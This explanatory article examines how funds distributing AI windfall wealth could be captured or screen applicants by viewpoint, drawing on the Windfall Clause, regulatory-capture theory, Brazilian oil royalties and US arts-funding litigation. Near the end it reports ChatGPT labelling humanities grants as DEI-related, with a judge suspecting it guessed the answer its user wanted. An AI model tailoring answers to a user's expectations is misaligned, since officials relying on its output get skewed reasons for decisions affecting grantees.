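# Political Capture and Viewpoint Screening in Funds That Distribute AI Wealth

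## What is an AI windfall, and who might hand it out?

An AI windfall is an extremely large profit or rise in share value that comes from artificial intelligence (AI). The idea is part of a debate about what should happen if a few companies end up with most of the money that AI makes. Some people in that debate want governments to tax those companies or own part of them. Others want the companies, or the founders and investors who grow rich from them, to give the money away. Either way, somebody has to decide who gets the money.

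Societies have made that kind of decision before. Arts councils choose which theatres to support, research councils choose which scientists to fund, and several oil-rich states have built investment funds for their citizens. Critics accuse such bodies of capture, meaning that a government, donor, profession or favoured group of recipients steadily steers decisions its own way. Critics also accuse them of viewpoint screening, meaning that applicants win or lose because of the opinions they or their work express. An AI fund would face the same accusations, with far more money at stake.

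### The Windfall Clause

Much of the vocabulary comes from researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University. Their short paper *The Windfall Clause* (2019) defined a windfall as profits that a firm could not earn without economically transformative breakthroughs in AI. The full report of the same name, by O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), defined it by size instead, with a rough threshold of annual profits equal to 1% of the world's economic output.

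The size test is much easier to apply, because accountants can measure a company's profits and the World Bank estimates world output, whereas nobody can say precisely how much of a profit came from a breakthrough. The size test is also very demanding. By the report's figures, Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06% of world output, and the state oil company Saudi Aramco was the only firm above 0.1%. The researchers found no company in history that had passed 1%.

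O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that an AI company pledge, in a binding contract signed well before it earned any windfall profits, to donate a set part of them if they ever came. The company would owe nothing at ordinary profit levels and a small amount as it approached the threshold, partly so that everyone could practise while the sums were low. Above the threshold, the rate would rise steeply. Their example schedule works like an income tax, with each rate applying only to the profit inside its bracket. They applied it to an imaginary firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, a year for which the OECD forecast world output of $268 trillion (both figures in 2010 dollars).

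| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in that slice | Donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | None | $0 |

The total is $488.12 billion for the year, a little under 10% of the firm's profit. The $5 trillion profit is illustrative, not a forecast. Each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket, so crossing a threshold never leaves a firm worse off, and the firm has no special reason to stop just short of one.

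A company might agree to this because the promise is cheap when made early. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a firm that in 2019 had a 1% chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060 onwards. Discounted at 10% a year, those payments have a present value of about $65 billion, and the 1% chance reduces the expected cost to about $650 million. That is roughly 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015, and a board could plausibly defend it to shareholders as the price of goodwill. The figure is very sensitive to its assumptions, though. With a 20% chance, the expected cost is about $13 billion, and an earlier windfall would raise it further. The researchers called the project time-sensitive, since a firm that can see the windfall coming has much less reason to sign.

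The schedule also counts only annual profits, and much of the AI wealth of 2026 consists of shares. OpenAI and Anthropic could each be worth more than $1 trillion when they list on the stock market, Prospect reported, although both have struggled to turn a profit. A profit-based clause would collect little from such companies. The 2020 report considered tying payments to a company's market value, which managers would find harder to push down without upsetting shareholders, but a firm might then owe money in a year when it made no profit. Another variant would have the firm hand over newly issued shares, so it wouldn't need cash to pay, but whoever received the shares would hold a large stake in an AI company.

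### Four tests for a distributor

The 2020 report uses the term "distributor" for the body that receives windfall money and passes it on. The distributor would be the other party to the contract, with a legal right to the payments. O'Keefe and colleagues did not settle on a design for it, but they set out four tests that a good one should pass.

Effectiveness means doing as much good as possible with each dollar or, more narrowly, repairing the specific harms of AI, such as unemployment. Accountability means that powerful people cannot use the money for their own narrow ends. Legitimacy means that the people the money should benefit, which in this plan is everybody, have some say in its use, for instance by electing some of the decision-makers or having the right to challenge them in court. Firm buy-in means that companies find the arrangement attractive enough to sign and then cooperate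 with. Suggested incentives range from public praise to some influence over the spending.

The researchers concede that the tests will sometimes conflict. In their own proposals, effectiveness and legitimacy conflict over where to spend the money. The most cost-effective projects tend to be in the poorest countries, so a fund that chose projects only by their results would spend little or nothing in most of the world, and people there might reasonably ask in what sense the money was theirs. The report suggests guaranteeing a yearly amount for projects in every country, perhaps in proportion to population. This would win those people's consent, but the money would have done more good elsewhere.

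Efforts to win firms' support for the clause conflict with accountability. The clause exists partly to limit how much a few rich companies can decide for everyone else, and letting a company influence the spending gives it back some of that power. Even the milder inducements raise this problem. One idea in the report is that grants could require recipients to publicise the firm's connection with their project, which would make a charity's funding depend on advertising its benefactor.

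Legitimacy and accountability can also conflict. The report lists intergovernmental organisations among the ways to give people a voice, but a government can use its seat to advance its own interests, and many governments do not represent their citizens very well. A more general tension underlies all of these conflicts. Experts use judgement to find good projects, and outsiders would want to influence that judgement. Strict rules leave less room for that influence, but they also make it harder for experts to choose well.

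How much these conflicts matter depends on where the money comes from. Companies' consent is a major concern in the Windfall Clause because signing is voluntary. If a government collected the money through a tax, their consent would matter much less, though they could still lobby, and the government would have the most power over the distributor.

### Three sketches

An appendix to the 2020 report outlines three possible distributors. O'Keefe and colleagues call them sketches and say the actual distributor might combine them.

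The Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would be a grant-making body run by experts in fields such as public health, economics and psychology, who would fund only highly cost-effective projects that improve human welfare. In theory, this design is the most effective. It also depends most heavily on a small group's judgement, so the report adds safeguards such as joint approval of grants and limits on what any one country can receive.

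The Windfall Trust would have every living person, or perhaps every adult, as an equal beneficiary. Trustees could pay the money out or invest it for later, and they would owe legal duties to everyone on Earth. Nobody would have to judge whether one person deserved more than another, so there would be no applicants to screen. The practical difficulties are in identifying and reaching billions of people, and the report leaves administration for later work. Companies should like that the trust might use its money to buy the donor firm or its assets, which would return some of the donation to the firm's investors. Beneficiaries might not consider that a good use of their money, and the report suggests that a majority of them might have to agree to it.

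The AI for Good Fund would use AI to advance the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which are aims such as ending hunger that the UN's member states have adopted. An oversight body would set up and fund several specialist teams, or "pods", for areas such as health or infrastructure, and each pod would choose its own projects. National governments, AI firms, development experts and elected representatives might share the seats on the oversight body.

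The report's weakest argument is that this design is secure. It assumes there is consensus on the pods' work, but governments that all want to end hunger can still disagree about whose farms to help and how. It also assumes that pods would spend free of improper influence from the oversight body. But that body could merge, split or close any pod based on its performance, so pod teams will pay attention to what its members like.

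### Collecting, holding, choosing and paying

To hand out a windfall, someone has to collect the money from the companies (by contract, tax or gift), hold and invest it, choose who will receive it, and pay them. If the windfall includes shares, whoever holds them also votes them. Paying becomes difficult when there are millions of recipients. One body could do all four steps, but existing institutions usually divide them, in different ways. Four kinds of institution offer most of the useful experience.

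A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund, often built from oil or mineral income. Norway set up its fund in 1990 to invest petroleum revenue, and according to Prospect it now manages more than $2 trillion, or over $390,000 per citizen. Alaska's far smaller fund pays each resident around $1,000 a year.

An arts council is a public body that gives government money to artists and to organizations such as theatres and museums. Its staff choose among applications, often with panels of people who work in the arts. Many arts councils follow the arm's-length principle, under which the government sets the budget and broad aims while an independent body picks the recipients.

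A research council does a similar job for science and scholarship, and most of its money goes to people in universities. It usually relies on peer review, in which other researchers in the field read and score each application. A board or senior official then makes the award, usually following the scores.

A regrantor is an organisation or person who gives away money that another donor supplied. A rich donor with no time to study a field might give $1 million to a specialist and let them decide who receives it. The arrangement can be quick and informal, and the donor can normally decline to renew it.

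| | Collecting | Holding | Choosing recipients | Paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state does this | Main task | Rarely; politicians usually decide | Sometimes, as in Alaska |
| Arts council | The state does this | Only briefly | Main task | Yes |
| Research council | The state does this | Only briefly | Main task | Yes, often through universities |
| Regrantor | The donor does this | Usually the donor | Main task | Either the regrantor or the donor |

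None of the four collects the money itself, and only the sovereign wealth fund is built to hold a great deal of it for long, so the success of any one of them supports only limited conclusions. Norway's record of investing oil money is very weak evidence about whether a similar body could choose fairly among a million applicants. An arts council does have experience of choosing, but that experience is hardly relevant to managing a trillion dollars of shares. The sketches in the 2020 report correspond to different rows of the table. The expert fund resembles a research council with a much wider remit, while the Windfall Trust is closer to Alaska's fund extended to the whole world.

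Some economists would spread ownership of the capital itself. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares a universal basic income, an unconditional cash payment to everyone, with "universal basic capital", which gives each person a right to a share of the income from capital. Payments under universal basic capital would grow automatically with the economy's stock of capital.

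### Proposals and funds in late 2026

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders published a bill in June 2026 that would take half the shares of large AI companies for a public fund. That month President Trump, who had ordered officials in 2025 to draft plans for a national wealth fund, talked about AI companies giving something back to the public. Prospect noted that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has suggested a 5% stake, and the magazine suspects he may be hoping for gentler regulation in return. In Britain, Labour MP Liam Byrne's *A Piece of the Machine* (2026) called for a National AI Dividend Fund.

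These plans cover how to collect and hold AI wealth in much more detail than how to distribute it. The Sanders bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describes at length the tax and the commission that would manage the shares, but it leaves Congress to divide the money between direct payments and services such as health care and housing.

They are also national plans, whereas the Windfall Clause was meant to benefit all humanity. Global proposals now exist mostly in papers; *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) still lists the Windfall Trust among the more ambitious options. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, expect governments to do more about inequality at home than abroad because they have stronger incentives to. They also warn that sharing across borders may become a tool in the rivalry between the United States and China,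 with poorer countries pressed to pick a supplier and left dependent on it. This is a concern about legitimacy in the 2020 report's sense, since a country can receive a share of the benefits and still have no say in the terms.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is already a very large fund. It held shares and share rights worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 and gave about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

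## What counts as capture or viewpoint screening?

Capture is often alleged but rarely proven. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* points out that no index ranks American agencies by how captured they are, and that people see capture in different places depending on their politics, with those on the left, for example, tending to see it in weak laws and lax enforcement. The founders and critics of an AI fund would therefore benefit from agreeing beforehand on what counts as evidence.

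### From Stigler to a standard of proof

The theory of capture began with the regulation of business. George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that industries usually obtain the rules that govern them and that those rules mainly serve the industry. By his account, American quotas on imported oil cost the country at least $5 billion a year. Each driver lost only a little, and a driver who objected would have had to study the policy and then persuade millions of others to care. The oil companies gained enough to make lobbying worthwhile, and they could offer politicians votes and campaign money. ProMarket (2021) explains that Stigler took part of this reasoning from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a compact group can organise more easily than a large, scattered one.

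Stigler's evidence fitted his theory only loosely. In the early 1930s, American states set stricter weight limits on trucks where railway journeys were short, which is where trucks took the most business from the railways. He also looked at when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, but more than half of those estimates were not statistically significant, and he conceded that they were not robust.

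Later researchers adopted Stigler's conclusion and also his method, which was to infer a policy's purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that every regulation leaves somebody richer, a point they take from the economist Roger Noll, so a researcher who looks for winners will always find some. They also question the use of an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general. Olney advised a railway president to leave the young Interstate Commerce Commission alone, because it would increasingly take the railways' view as it got older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railways captured the commission, but it shows only that one interested observer expected them to.

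Carpenter and Moss therefore set a demanding standard for anyone who alleges capture. The accuser must set out a model of the public interest that other people could challenge and show to be wrong. The accuser must also show that policy moved away from that interest and towards a special one, and that the special interest intended this and took action that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. A motive is not enough, and neither is a benefit, since an industry can gain from a rule by accident. Their best candidate is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline business and let in no new trunk airlines between its creation in 1938 and Stigler's article. Even there, they consider the proof of the airlines' intent and action elusive.

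They accept that this standard will miss some real cases, because they think false diagnoses are far more common. That preference makes sense for scholars but less so for a fund's trustees, because beneficiaries lose just as much when money goes elsewhere out of habit as when somebody diverts it on purpose. Trustees should correct a persistent skew without waiting for proof of intent, and use the word "capture" only when somebody deliberately caused the skew.

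It is hard to define the public interest that a regulator should serve. Carpenter, writing on ProMarket, suggests looking for it in the statutes that Congress has passed. A similar test is easier to apply to a fund, because its founding document should name its beneficiaries. But a company or government may have helped write that document. If it wrote its own interests into the text, comparing the grants with the text would not reveal the problem.

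### How grant-makers differ from regulators

Firms may fight a regulator that imposes costs on them, but a grant-maker gives its recipients money, so they have strong reason to defend it and influence it. The rest of the public has little reason to watch. Suppose a fund gives $1 billion a year to 2,000 organisations in a country of 50 million adults, and the organisations persuade it to shift $100 million from the public's priorities to their own. Each organisation gains $50,000 on average, enough to pay for a good deal of lobbying, while each adult loses $2. The loss per person would still be small at the scale of an AI windfall. The 2020 Windfall Clause report describes a hypothetical firm that would donate $488 billion in a year, and diverting a tenth of that would mean a loss of about $6 for each person now alive.

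Grant-makers also lack some of the organised opposition that regulators face. Stigler found that states with a lot of livestock licensed vets later, probably because farmers, who would pay the higher fees, could organise against licensing. The natural opponents of a biased fund are the applicants it refuses, but many of them hope to apply again and so may be reluctant to object.

Cash has one built-in protection against capture, which is dilution. Each recipient's share shrinks as more people divide the same money. Stigler thought this was why industries often prefer rules to subsidies. He predicted that America's leading universities would end up with much smaller shares of federal research money because they had found no way to exclude other claimants. If Stigler was right, established recipients will put their effort into eligibility rules. Requiring applicants to have a minimum size or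 a record of previous grants keeps newcomers out and can be presented as quality control.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Under weak capture, a regulation is still better for the public than none. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government scrapped or replaced it. For a fund, the natural comparison is with a universal payment, an equal sum to every beneficiary. A fund that favours its friends but still does more good than equal payments would suffer from weak capture. A fund that does less good would suffer from strong capture, and it should stop choosing recipients or start again with a new design.

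### Who might capture a fund

The groups most likely to capture a fund are governments, donors, professions and recipients. A government sets the fund's budget and appoints its board, and it may want money for marginal districts or silence from its critics. A regrantor that hopes for another year's money may favour what its donor likes without being told to. With AI money, the donor may also be the company whose conduct some grantees want to study. A profession gains influence when its members sit on the fund's panels, since people tend to respect the kind of work they do themselves. Recipients can lobby, and a fund has good reason to consult them about its rules because they know the field.

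These groups overlap, and a defence against one can strengthen another. The arm's-length principle, for example, reduces ministers' influence but often increases the profession's, and many panel members will also be applying for grants.

Professional influence is the hardest kind to fit to Carpenter and Moss's standard. James Kwak's chapter in their book describes "cultural capture", in which regulators come to share an industry's assumptions, perhaps without noticing. Carpenter and Moss count this as capture only if the industry deliberately shaped those assumptions for its own gain and this harmed the public. By that standard, a panel of professors who sincerely believe that professors do the best research has not captured anything, even if outsiders with good projects have almost no chance.

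### Where a fund can screen opinions

Viewpoint screening is a separate problem from capture. A minister can capture a fund by steering its grants to friends, whatever their opinions, and a panel that nobody controls can still mark down views it finds distasteful. Reviewers may also screen out of habit, without intending to. Screening can happen at five points.

| Point | How a fund could screen opinions there | Evidence it would leave |
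|---|---|---|
| Mission | The founding document commits the fund to "traditional values" or to "social justice" | The text itself |
| Eligibility rules | Applicants must sign a statement of belief, or groups that have campaigned against the government cannot apply | The text, though perhaps not the reason for it |
| Choice of reviewers | A director appoints panels from one school of thought | Reviewers' names, if the fund publishes them |
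| Override | A minister, board or donor strikes out a grant that the panel recommended | A difference between the panel's list and the final awards |
| Termination | The fund ends a grant after the recipient says something unwelcome | A letter, with whatever reason it gives |

Early screening can affect far more people than a later override and provoke far less protest. An eligibility rule can exclude thousands of organisations without any of them receiving a refusal. An override, such as a minister's veto of a research grant, affects a named applicant who can go to the newspapers. Judging a fund only by its public disputes would therefore give too much weight to overrides.

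Every fund has to refuse most of what people might ask for, and refusing a topic is different from refusing an opinion. A fund that pays only for solar research is setting priorities when it turns away every proposal about nuclear power, whether the applicants want more reactors or none. A fund for research on all energy sources is screening viewpoints if its panel approves studies by opponents of nuclear power and rejects equally good studies by supporters, or the reverse. One test for screening is whether the decision would change if the application expressed the opposite opinion but had the same topic and quality.

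Cases are harder to judge when nearly everyone who studies a topic leans the same way, because a rule about the topic can then work as a rule about opinions. A government that closes a research programme on police violence, or one on benefit fraud, may know which side's applications it will end. The reasons officials gave at the time would be useful evidence, along with how they treated comparable topics.

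An applicant's opinion can also affect the quality of a proposal. An engineer who denies that radiation is dangerous has written a worse proposal, and a panel can mark it down if it can point to the facts the applicant got wrong. Some funds also exist to promote an opinion. A campaigner's private foundation can openly support one side, and applicants on the other side will know not to apply. A fund presented as belonging to everyone has much less freedom to do this.

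### How to detect it

Capture and viewpoint screening are difficult to measure when applicants censor themselves, changing or withholding work because they expect a refusal, since this leaves no refusal to count. Suppose 200 equally good potential applicants are split evenly between two opposing views, and a panel approves one in five applications. If 60 people on one side don't apply because they expect hostility, the panel receives 40 applications from that side and 100 from the other, and awards 8 grants and 20. Both success rates are 20%, so the fund looks fair. The applicants' fear might be mistaken, in which case the grants are lopsided even though nobody at the fund has screened anyone for their views.

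Paired applications give the clearest evidence of whether reviewers screen for viewpoint. An experimenter writes two versions of a proposal that differ only in the opinion they express, and gives each reviewer one version at random, as researchers have done with academic reviewers. If one version does worse by more than chance would explain, the opinion is the cause. By the usual statistical conventions, however, detecting a fall in approval from 30% to 20% takes about 290 reviews of each version, more than a small programme could supply. The method also tests only the reviewers, so a fund could pass and still screen people through its eligibility rules or its board. Reviewers who read alone in an experiment may behave differently from a panel that meets and argues.

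Override records show where someone with authority departed from the panel's advice. An auditor can compare the panel's list with the final awards to see whether the reversals mostly favor one side. Some reversals have good reasons, such as the discovery of fraud, so the auditor also needs the written explanations. A low number of overrides is hard to interpret, because the panel may respect the board's judgment or may be leaving controversial applications off its list because it expects a veto.

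An auditor can also check whether applications expressing one viewpoint win less often than others with the same score. This can reveal bias that enters after scoring, but not bias in the scores themselves. If reviewers take ten points off every application that expresses an unpopular view, one that scored 70 deserved 80, but a fund that treats it like any other 70 will look fair on this test. Somebody also has to decide which viewpoint each application expresses, and their own political views may affect that decision.

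Changes in applicants' wording are the best available sign of self-censorship. A researcher can count how often certain terms appear in applications before and after a new government, donor or rule arrives. Vocabulary also changes with fashion, so the researcher needs to make the same count for another funder. If a term becomes 30% rarer at the affected fund and 5% rarer at the other, applicants are probably avoiding it. The researcher cannot tell from these counts whether applicants changed their projects or only their titles, and the counts miss people who decided not to apply. A survey of potential applicants would help to find those people, but it would measure how they expected the fund to treat them, not how it would have treated them.

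### Does sudden money make politics worse?

An AI windfall could arrive quickly, and its beneficiaries would not have paid for it in taxes. Brazil is an unusually good place to test how such money affects the politicians who control it, because rules there give some towns much more money than others for reasons unrelated to how well their mayors govern.

*The Political Resource Curse* (Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues, 2013) studies Brazilian municipalities, which receive federal payments that rise in steps with population. A municipality just above a threshold, such as 10,189 inhabitants, is due a larger payment than a similar one just below it in the same state. The federal government also picks municipalities by lottery for audits, and the researchers used these to measure corruption in 1,202 of them. Auditors found some irregularity in 79% and severe violations, such as rigged contracts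 or fraud, in 46%.

In the 2012 version of the paper, a 10% increase in payments raised the share of towns with any irregularity by 4.7 percentage points and the share with severe violations by 7.3. It also cut the share of the mayor's challengers with a degree by 2.7 points and raised the mayor's chance of re-election by 4 points. Brollo and colleagues explain this with a model in which voters see public services but not theft. When the budget grows, a mayor can steal more and still provide services that satisfy voters. Office also becomes more attractive to less able candidates, who have less to lose if auditors catch them, so the mayor faces weaker rivals. In line with the model, voters punished exposed corruption less in towns just above the thresholds.

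The results apply most directly to small towns near the thresholds, and the broad measure of corruption includes some simple mismanagement. Brollo and colleagues also cite earlier work by Stephan Litschig, which found that the same kind of payment in the 1980s increased spending on schools and improved literacy.

Caselli and Michaels (2013), in *Do oil windfalls improve living standards?*, studied towns that receive royalties from offshore oil. The rigs are far out at sea and buy almost nothing from these towns, so the oil affects them almost entirely through the royalties. The researchers compared 31 coastal areas that had offshore oil with 156 that had none. After adjusting for geography, they found that the two groups had looked similar in 1970, before most of the offshore discoveries.

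For each extra real of oil revenue, town governments reported spending about 18 cents more on housing and urban development, 14 on education, 13 on transport and 10 on health. But Caselli and Michaels found no overall improvement in housing or roads, although they found some gains in rubbish collection and, by 2005, in the number of teachers and classrooms. Average household income did not rise measurably, though the poorest fifth of households gained about ten cents per real. If mayors had divided the money equally, the income of every fifth would have risen by a full real.

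Caselli and Michaels suspect embezzlement, but their evidence for it is circumstantial, such as a 2008 case in Campos dos Goytacazes in which the authorities accused senior officials of diverting the equivalent of $140 million. Without the two areas that produce the most oil per person, their estimates change little but become far less precise. A 2004 survey in Campos, then the country's largest oil producer, bears directly on Stigler's argument about attention. In it, 66% of respondents underestimated how much oil money their town received, and only 15% overestimated it.

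Other studies of the same royalties mostly agree that politicians benefit more than residents. Monteiro and Ferraz (2010) found that towns hired many more employees without significantly improving education or health services. Incumbents gained a large advantage at the next election, but it later disappeared. *The Effects of Oil Windfalls on Political Corruption* found that a one-standard-deviation increase in royalties raised corruption by 29%.

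None of these studies measured viewpoint screening, and a mayor has more ways to misuse money than a grant panel does. Their most relevant lesson for an AI fund is about the institutions that exist before the money arrives. *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu, 2026) followed 939 municipalities through the elections of 2000 to 2012 and measured the strength of each town's institutions by how much local tax it collected in 2000. A one-standard-deviation increase in royalties raised the incumbent's chance of re-election by about 6.5 points where institutions were weak, but had no significant effect where they were strong. Local tax is a crude measure of whether anybody checks the mayor, but the researchers got similar results when they counted local councils that oversee services such as education.

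Their study stops in 2012 because a law passed the next year took away most of the mayors' discretion, reserving 75% of royalties for education and 25% for health. Such a rule limits what officials can claim to spend money on, but it would not by itself have stopped the losses that Caselli and Michaels found, because the mayors had already reported spending much of the missing money on schools, clinics and housing. Agência Pública's *Towns awash with oil royalties are still among the poorest in Brazil* (2025) reports that Campos still has poor sanitation, healthcare and state education.

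## Are arts councils independent of governments?

In Brazil, oil money helped sitting mayors most where there were few checks on them before it arrived. Many governments have tried to create such a check on themselves by letting an arm's-length arts council choose which artists to fund. This arrangement is eighty years old, and its failures include some of the best-documented cases of viewpoint screening.

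### The British model

During the Second World War the British government paid for concerts, plays and exhibitions through the Council for the Encouragement of Music and the Arts. In 1946 a royal charter turned it into the Arts Council of Great Britain. The economist John Maynard Keynes, who had chaired the wartime council and planned its successor, wanted the Treasury to pay for art without instructing artists. Ministers set the Arts Council's yearly grant and appointed its members, and the members decided who received the money.

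According to *Distance or Intimacy?*, a study of the council's relations with government, supporters believe that the council can run its own affairs without political interference and that the state can support art without approving or censoring it. Ministers also benefit, since they can disclaim responsibility for a play that offends people.

The critic Raymond Williams, who had sat on the council, doubted that the arm's-length principle made it independent, observing in 1979 that a body normally directs its own arm. He argued that ministers rarely needed to give orders because they chose members from a small social circle whose outlook they already shared. His claim can be tested only when a council and ministers disagree, because a compliant council and an independent one that happens to agree with ministers will make the same grants.

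*The Arm's Length Principle and the Arts* (Harry Chartrand and Claire McCaughey, 1989) compares this arrangement with three others, sorting states by the role each plays in paying for art.

| Role of the state | How the money flows | Who chooses the art | Usual example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitator | Tax relief on donations | Private donors | United States |
| Patron | A grant to an arm's-length council | The council and its expert panels | Britain |
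| Architect | A ministry of culture's budget | Ministers and officials | France |
| Engineer | State ownership of studios, theatres and publishers | The ruling party | Soviet Union |

Each role creates an opportunity for capture. A facilitator state gives influence to the rich and a patron state gives it to the arts profession, while the other two roles leave it with the government. A country can play several roles at once and move between them. Chartrand recalls in Arts Management Network's *Funding the Fine Arts* that he drafted the paper in 1985 as research director of the Canada Council. The council is itself an arm's-length body, so he had a stake in the comparison.

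### Obscenity and the American endowment

The United States relies heavily on tax relief to support culture, but since 1965 it has also funded it directly. That year Congress created the National Endowment for the Arts (NEA) and the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which supports subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. At each, panels of specialists read applications, a council of presidential appointees makes recommendations, and a chair, also appointed by the President, makes the final decision.

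A major crisis for the NEA began in 1989 over the work of two photographers. Andres Serrano had photographed a crucifix submerged in urine, and a touring exhibition of Robert Mapplethorpe's work included homoerotic and sadomasochistic images. The NEA had funded an art centre in North Carolina and a museum in Philadelphia, which had chosen the photographers, but Congress blamed the NEA. It cut the NEA's budget by $45,000, the sum of the two awards, and barred it from funding work the agency considered obscene. The NEA then required grantees to promise in writing to comply, until a federal court struck down the pledge in 1991.

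In June 1990 the NEA's chair, John Frohnmayer, refused grants to four performance artists whom a panel had recommended: Karen Finley, John Fleck, Holly Hughes and Tim Miller. Much of their work dealt with sexuality. They sued, and the government eventually paid them to settle their claims over the refused grants. Meanwhile Congress had replaced the obscenity rule with a milder clause directing the chair to consider "general standards of decency" and respect for Americans' varied beliefs. The artists also challenged that clause.

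In *NEA v. Finley* (1998), eight of the nine Supreme Court justices voted to uphold the decency clause, but for different reasons. Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the Court, found that the clause did not on its face exclude any opinion, because the chair had to consider decency but could still fund an indecent work. She added that the Court would face a different case if the NEA used its grants to punish disfavoured views. Antonin Scalia, joined by Clarence Thomas, thought the clause clearly did discriminate by viewpoint but was constitutional, because an artist without a grant is still free to make art. David Souter, who dissented, agreed with Scalia that it discriminated and would have struck it down.

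Without needing a Supreme Court ruling, Congress had already cut the NEA's budget from about $162 million in 1995 to about $99 million in 1996 and ended most grants to individual artists. The four artists had received their money, but few others like them could apply for grants afterward.

### What American law forbids a funder to do

In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, federal judge Colleen McMahon (2026) explains that a government may refuse a grant for almost any reason, but not to suppress an opinion. How much freedom it has depends on whose speech it is paying for.

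A government can choose the message when it pays people to deliver its own, but it cannot favour some views over others when it sets up a programme to support other people's speech. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the US Supreme Court let the government bar the family-planning projects it funded from counselling patients about abortion. In *Rosenberger* (1995), the Court ruled against the University of Virginia, which had paid the printing costs of student publications but refused to pay for a Christian one. In 2013 the Court also stopped the government from making groups adopt a policy against prostitution as a condition of receiving money to fight AIDS.

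Courts decide whether the government or a grantee is speaking by looking at the history of the programme, whom the public would take to be the speaker, and how far officials control the content. McMahon found that all three factors showed humanities grants to support the grantees' own speech. Congress founded the NEH to encourage freedom of thought, the NEH's own terms require a notice that a grantee's views are not necessarily the agency's, and scholars keep the copyright in what they write. Courts would probably reach the same conclusion about an American public fund that gave AI money to writers, researchers or campaigners. A private foundation could fund only people who agree with it, because the First Amendment restrains governments, not private donors.

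### The "gender ideology" condition

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump signed an order against federal funding of "gender ideology", his administration's term for the idea that a person's gender can differ from their sex. The NEA soon required applicants to certify that they would not use its money to promote "gender ideology". Rhode Island Latino Arts and three other arts groups sued.

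Judge William Smith denied arts groups an immediate injunction against the National Endowment for the Arts (NEA) in April 2025. JURIST's *US federal judge declines to block Trump ‘gender ideology’ ban* (2025) reported that he thought their constitutional claim was likely to succeed, but that the NEA had temporarily dropped its restriction on promoting gender ideology while it reconsidered. The NEA then adopted a vaguer policy that would have let it count such promotion against an application. That September, Smith ruled that this policy also violated the First Amendment, as Rhode Island PBS's *Rhode Island Latino Arts Wins First Amendment Court Battle* reported.

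The 2025 policy fails the test of keeping the topic and reversing the opinion. A play that mocked transgender people and a play that celebrated them would share a subject, but only the second would lose marks. Like Congress's decency clause, the policy lets the chair weigh a factor case by case. But the clause named broad standards that could count against many different viewpoints, while the policy named one side of a dispute.

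The government appealed to the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston. In June 2026 the National Coalition Against Censorship (2026) and several writers' organisations filed a brief supporting the arts groups. The appeal may settle how much practical force O'Connor's warning has.

### How officials cancelled 1,400 humanities grants

In early April 2025, the administration cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the NEH had already awarded. Nothing similar had happened in the agency's history. Adam Wolfson, a senior official, testified that he could recall only "a couple" of terminations in roughly two decades, all involving grantees who had broken the terms. Chairs had followed the council's recommendations more than 90% of the time.

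Court records show how officials made the selection. NEH staff first rated Biden-era grants as high, medium, low or not applicable for their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and gender ideology. On 12 March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office that Trump had created. Neither had worked in grant-making or the humanities. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal", "immigrants" and "melting pot", and sorted the results under headings that included "Craziest Grants".

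Fox then pasted the short description of each grant that staff had marked as not applicable into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He required an answer that began with yes or no and stayed under 120 characters. He never defined DEI, and neither man read the applications.

ChatGPT answered yes for a project to recover damaged ancient texts attributed to Moses, because they offered insight into Jewish thought. It also answered yes for a history of how plastics firms changed city building codes, a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs and a plan to digitise old medical books with liftable flaps. McMahon suspected that the software had guessed which answer its user wanted. But the wording of the prompt alone could explain many of these answers, because almost anything in the humanities relates "at all" to culture or identity, and Fox gave no instruction to narrow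 the question.

DOGE cancelled nearly every grant, so ChatGPT's classifications probably had little effect on the outcome. Michael McDonald, the acting chair, asked DOGE to spare the projects whose listed rationale showed no link to DEI, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused. They also cancelled grants without a DEI label, on the grounds that the previous administration had awarded them. Their lists marked about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared about 40, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson. ChatGPT mainly provided a written reason for each cancellation.

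McDonald did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT, and under questioning he disowned several of its rationales. He had already told Fox by email that "it's your decision" whether to stop funding a project. DOGE staff wrote the termination letters, typed his name at the bottom and sent them from an outside address. The letters said the agency was redirecting its funds "in furtherance of the President's agenda" and did not mention ChatGPT.

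The government argued that it had lawfully carried out the President's orders and cut spending, and that McDonald had made the final decisions. McMahon rejected these arguments in May 2026. She ruled that the cancellations discriminated by viewpoint and by association with the Biden administration, that they unlawfully sorted people by traits such as race and sex, and that DOGE had no legal power to make the cancellations.

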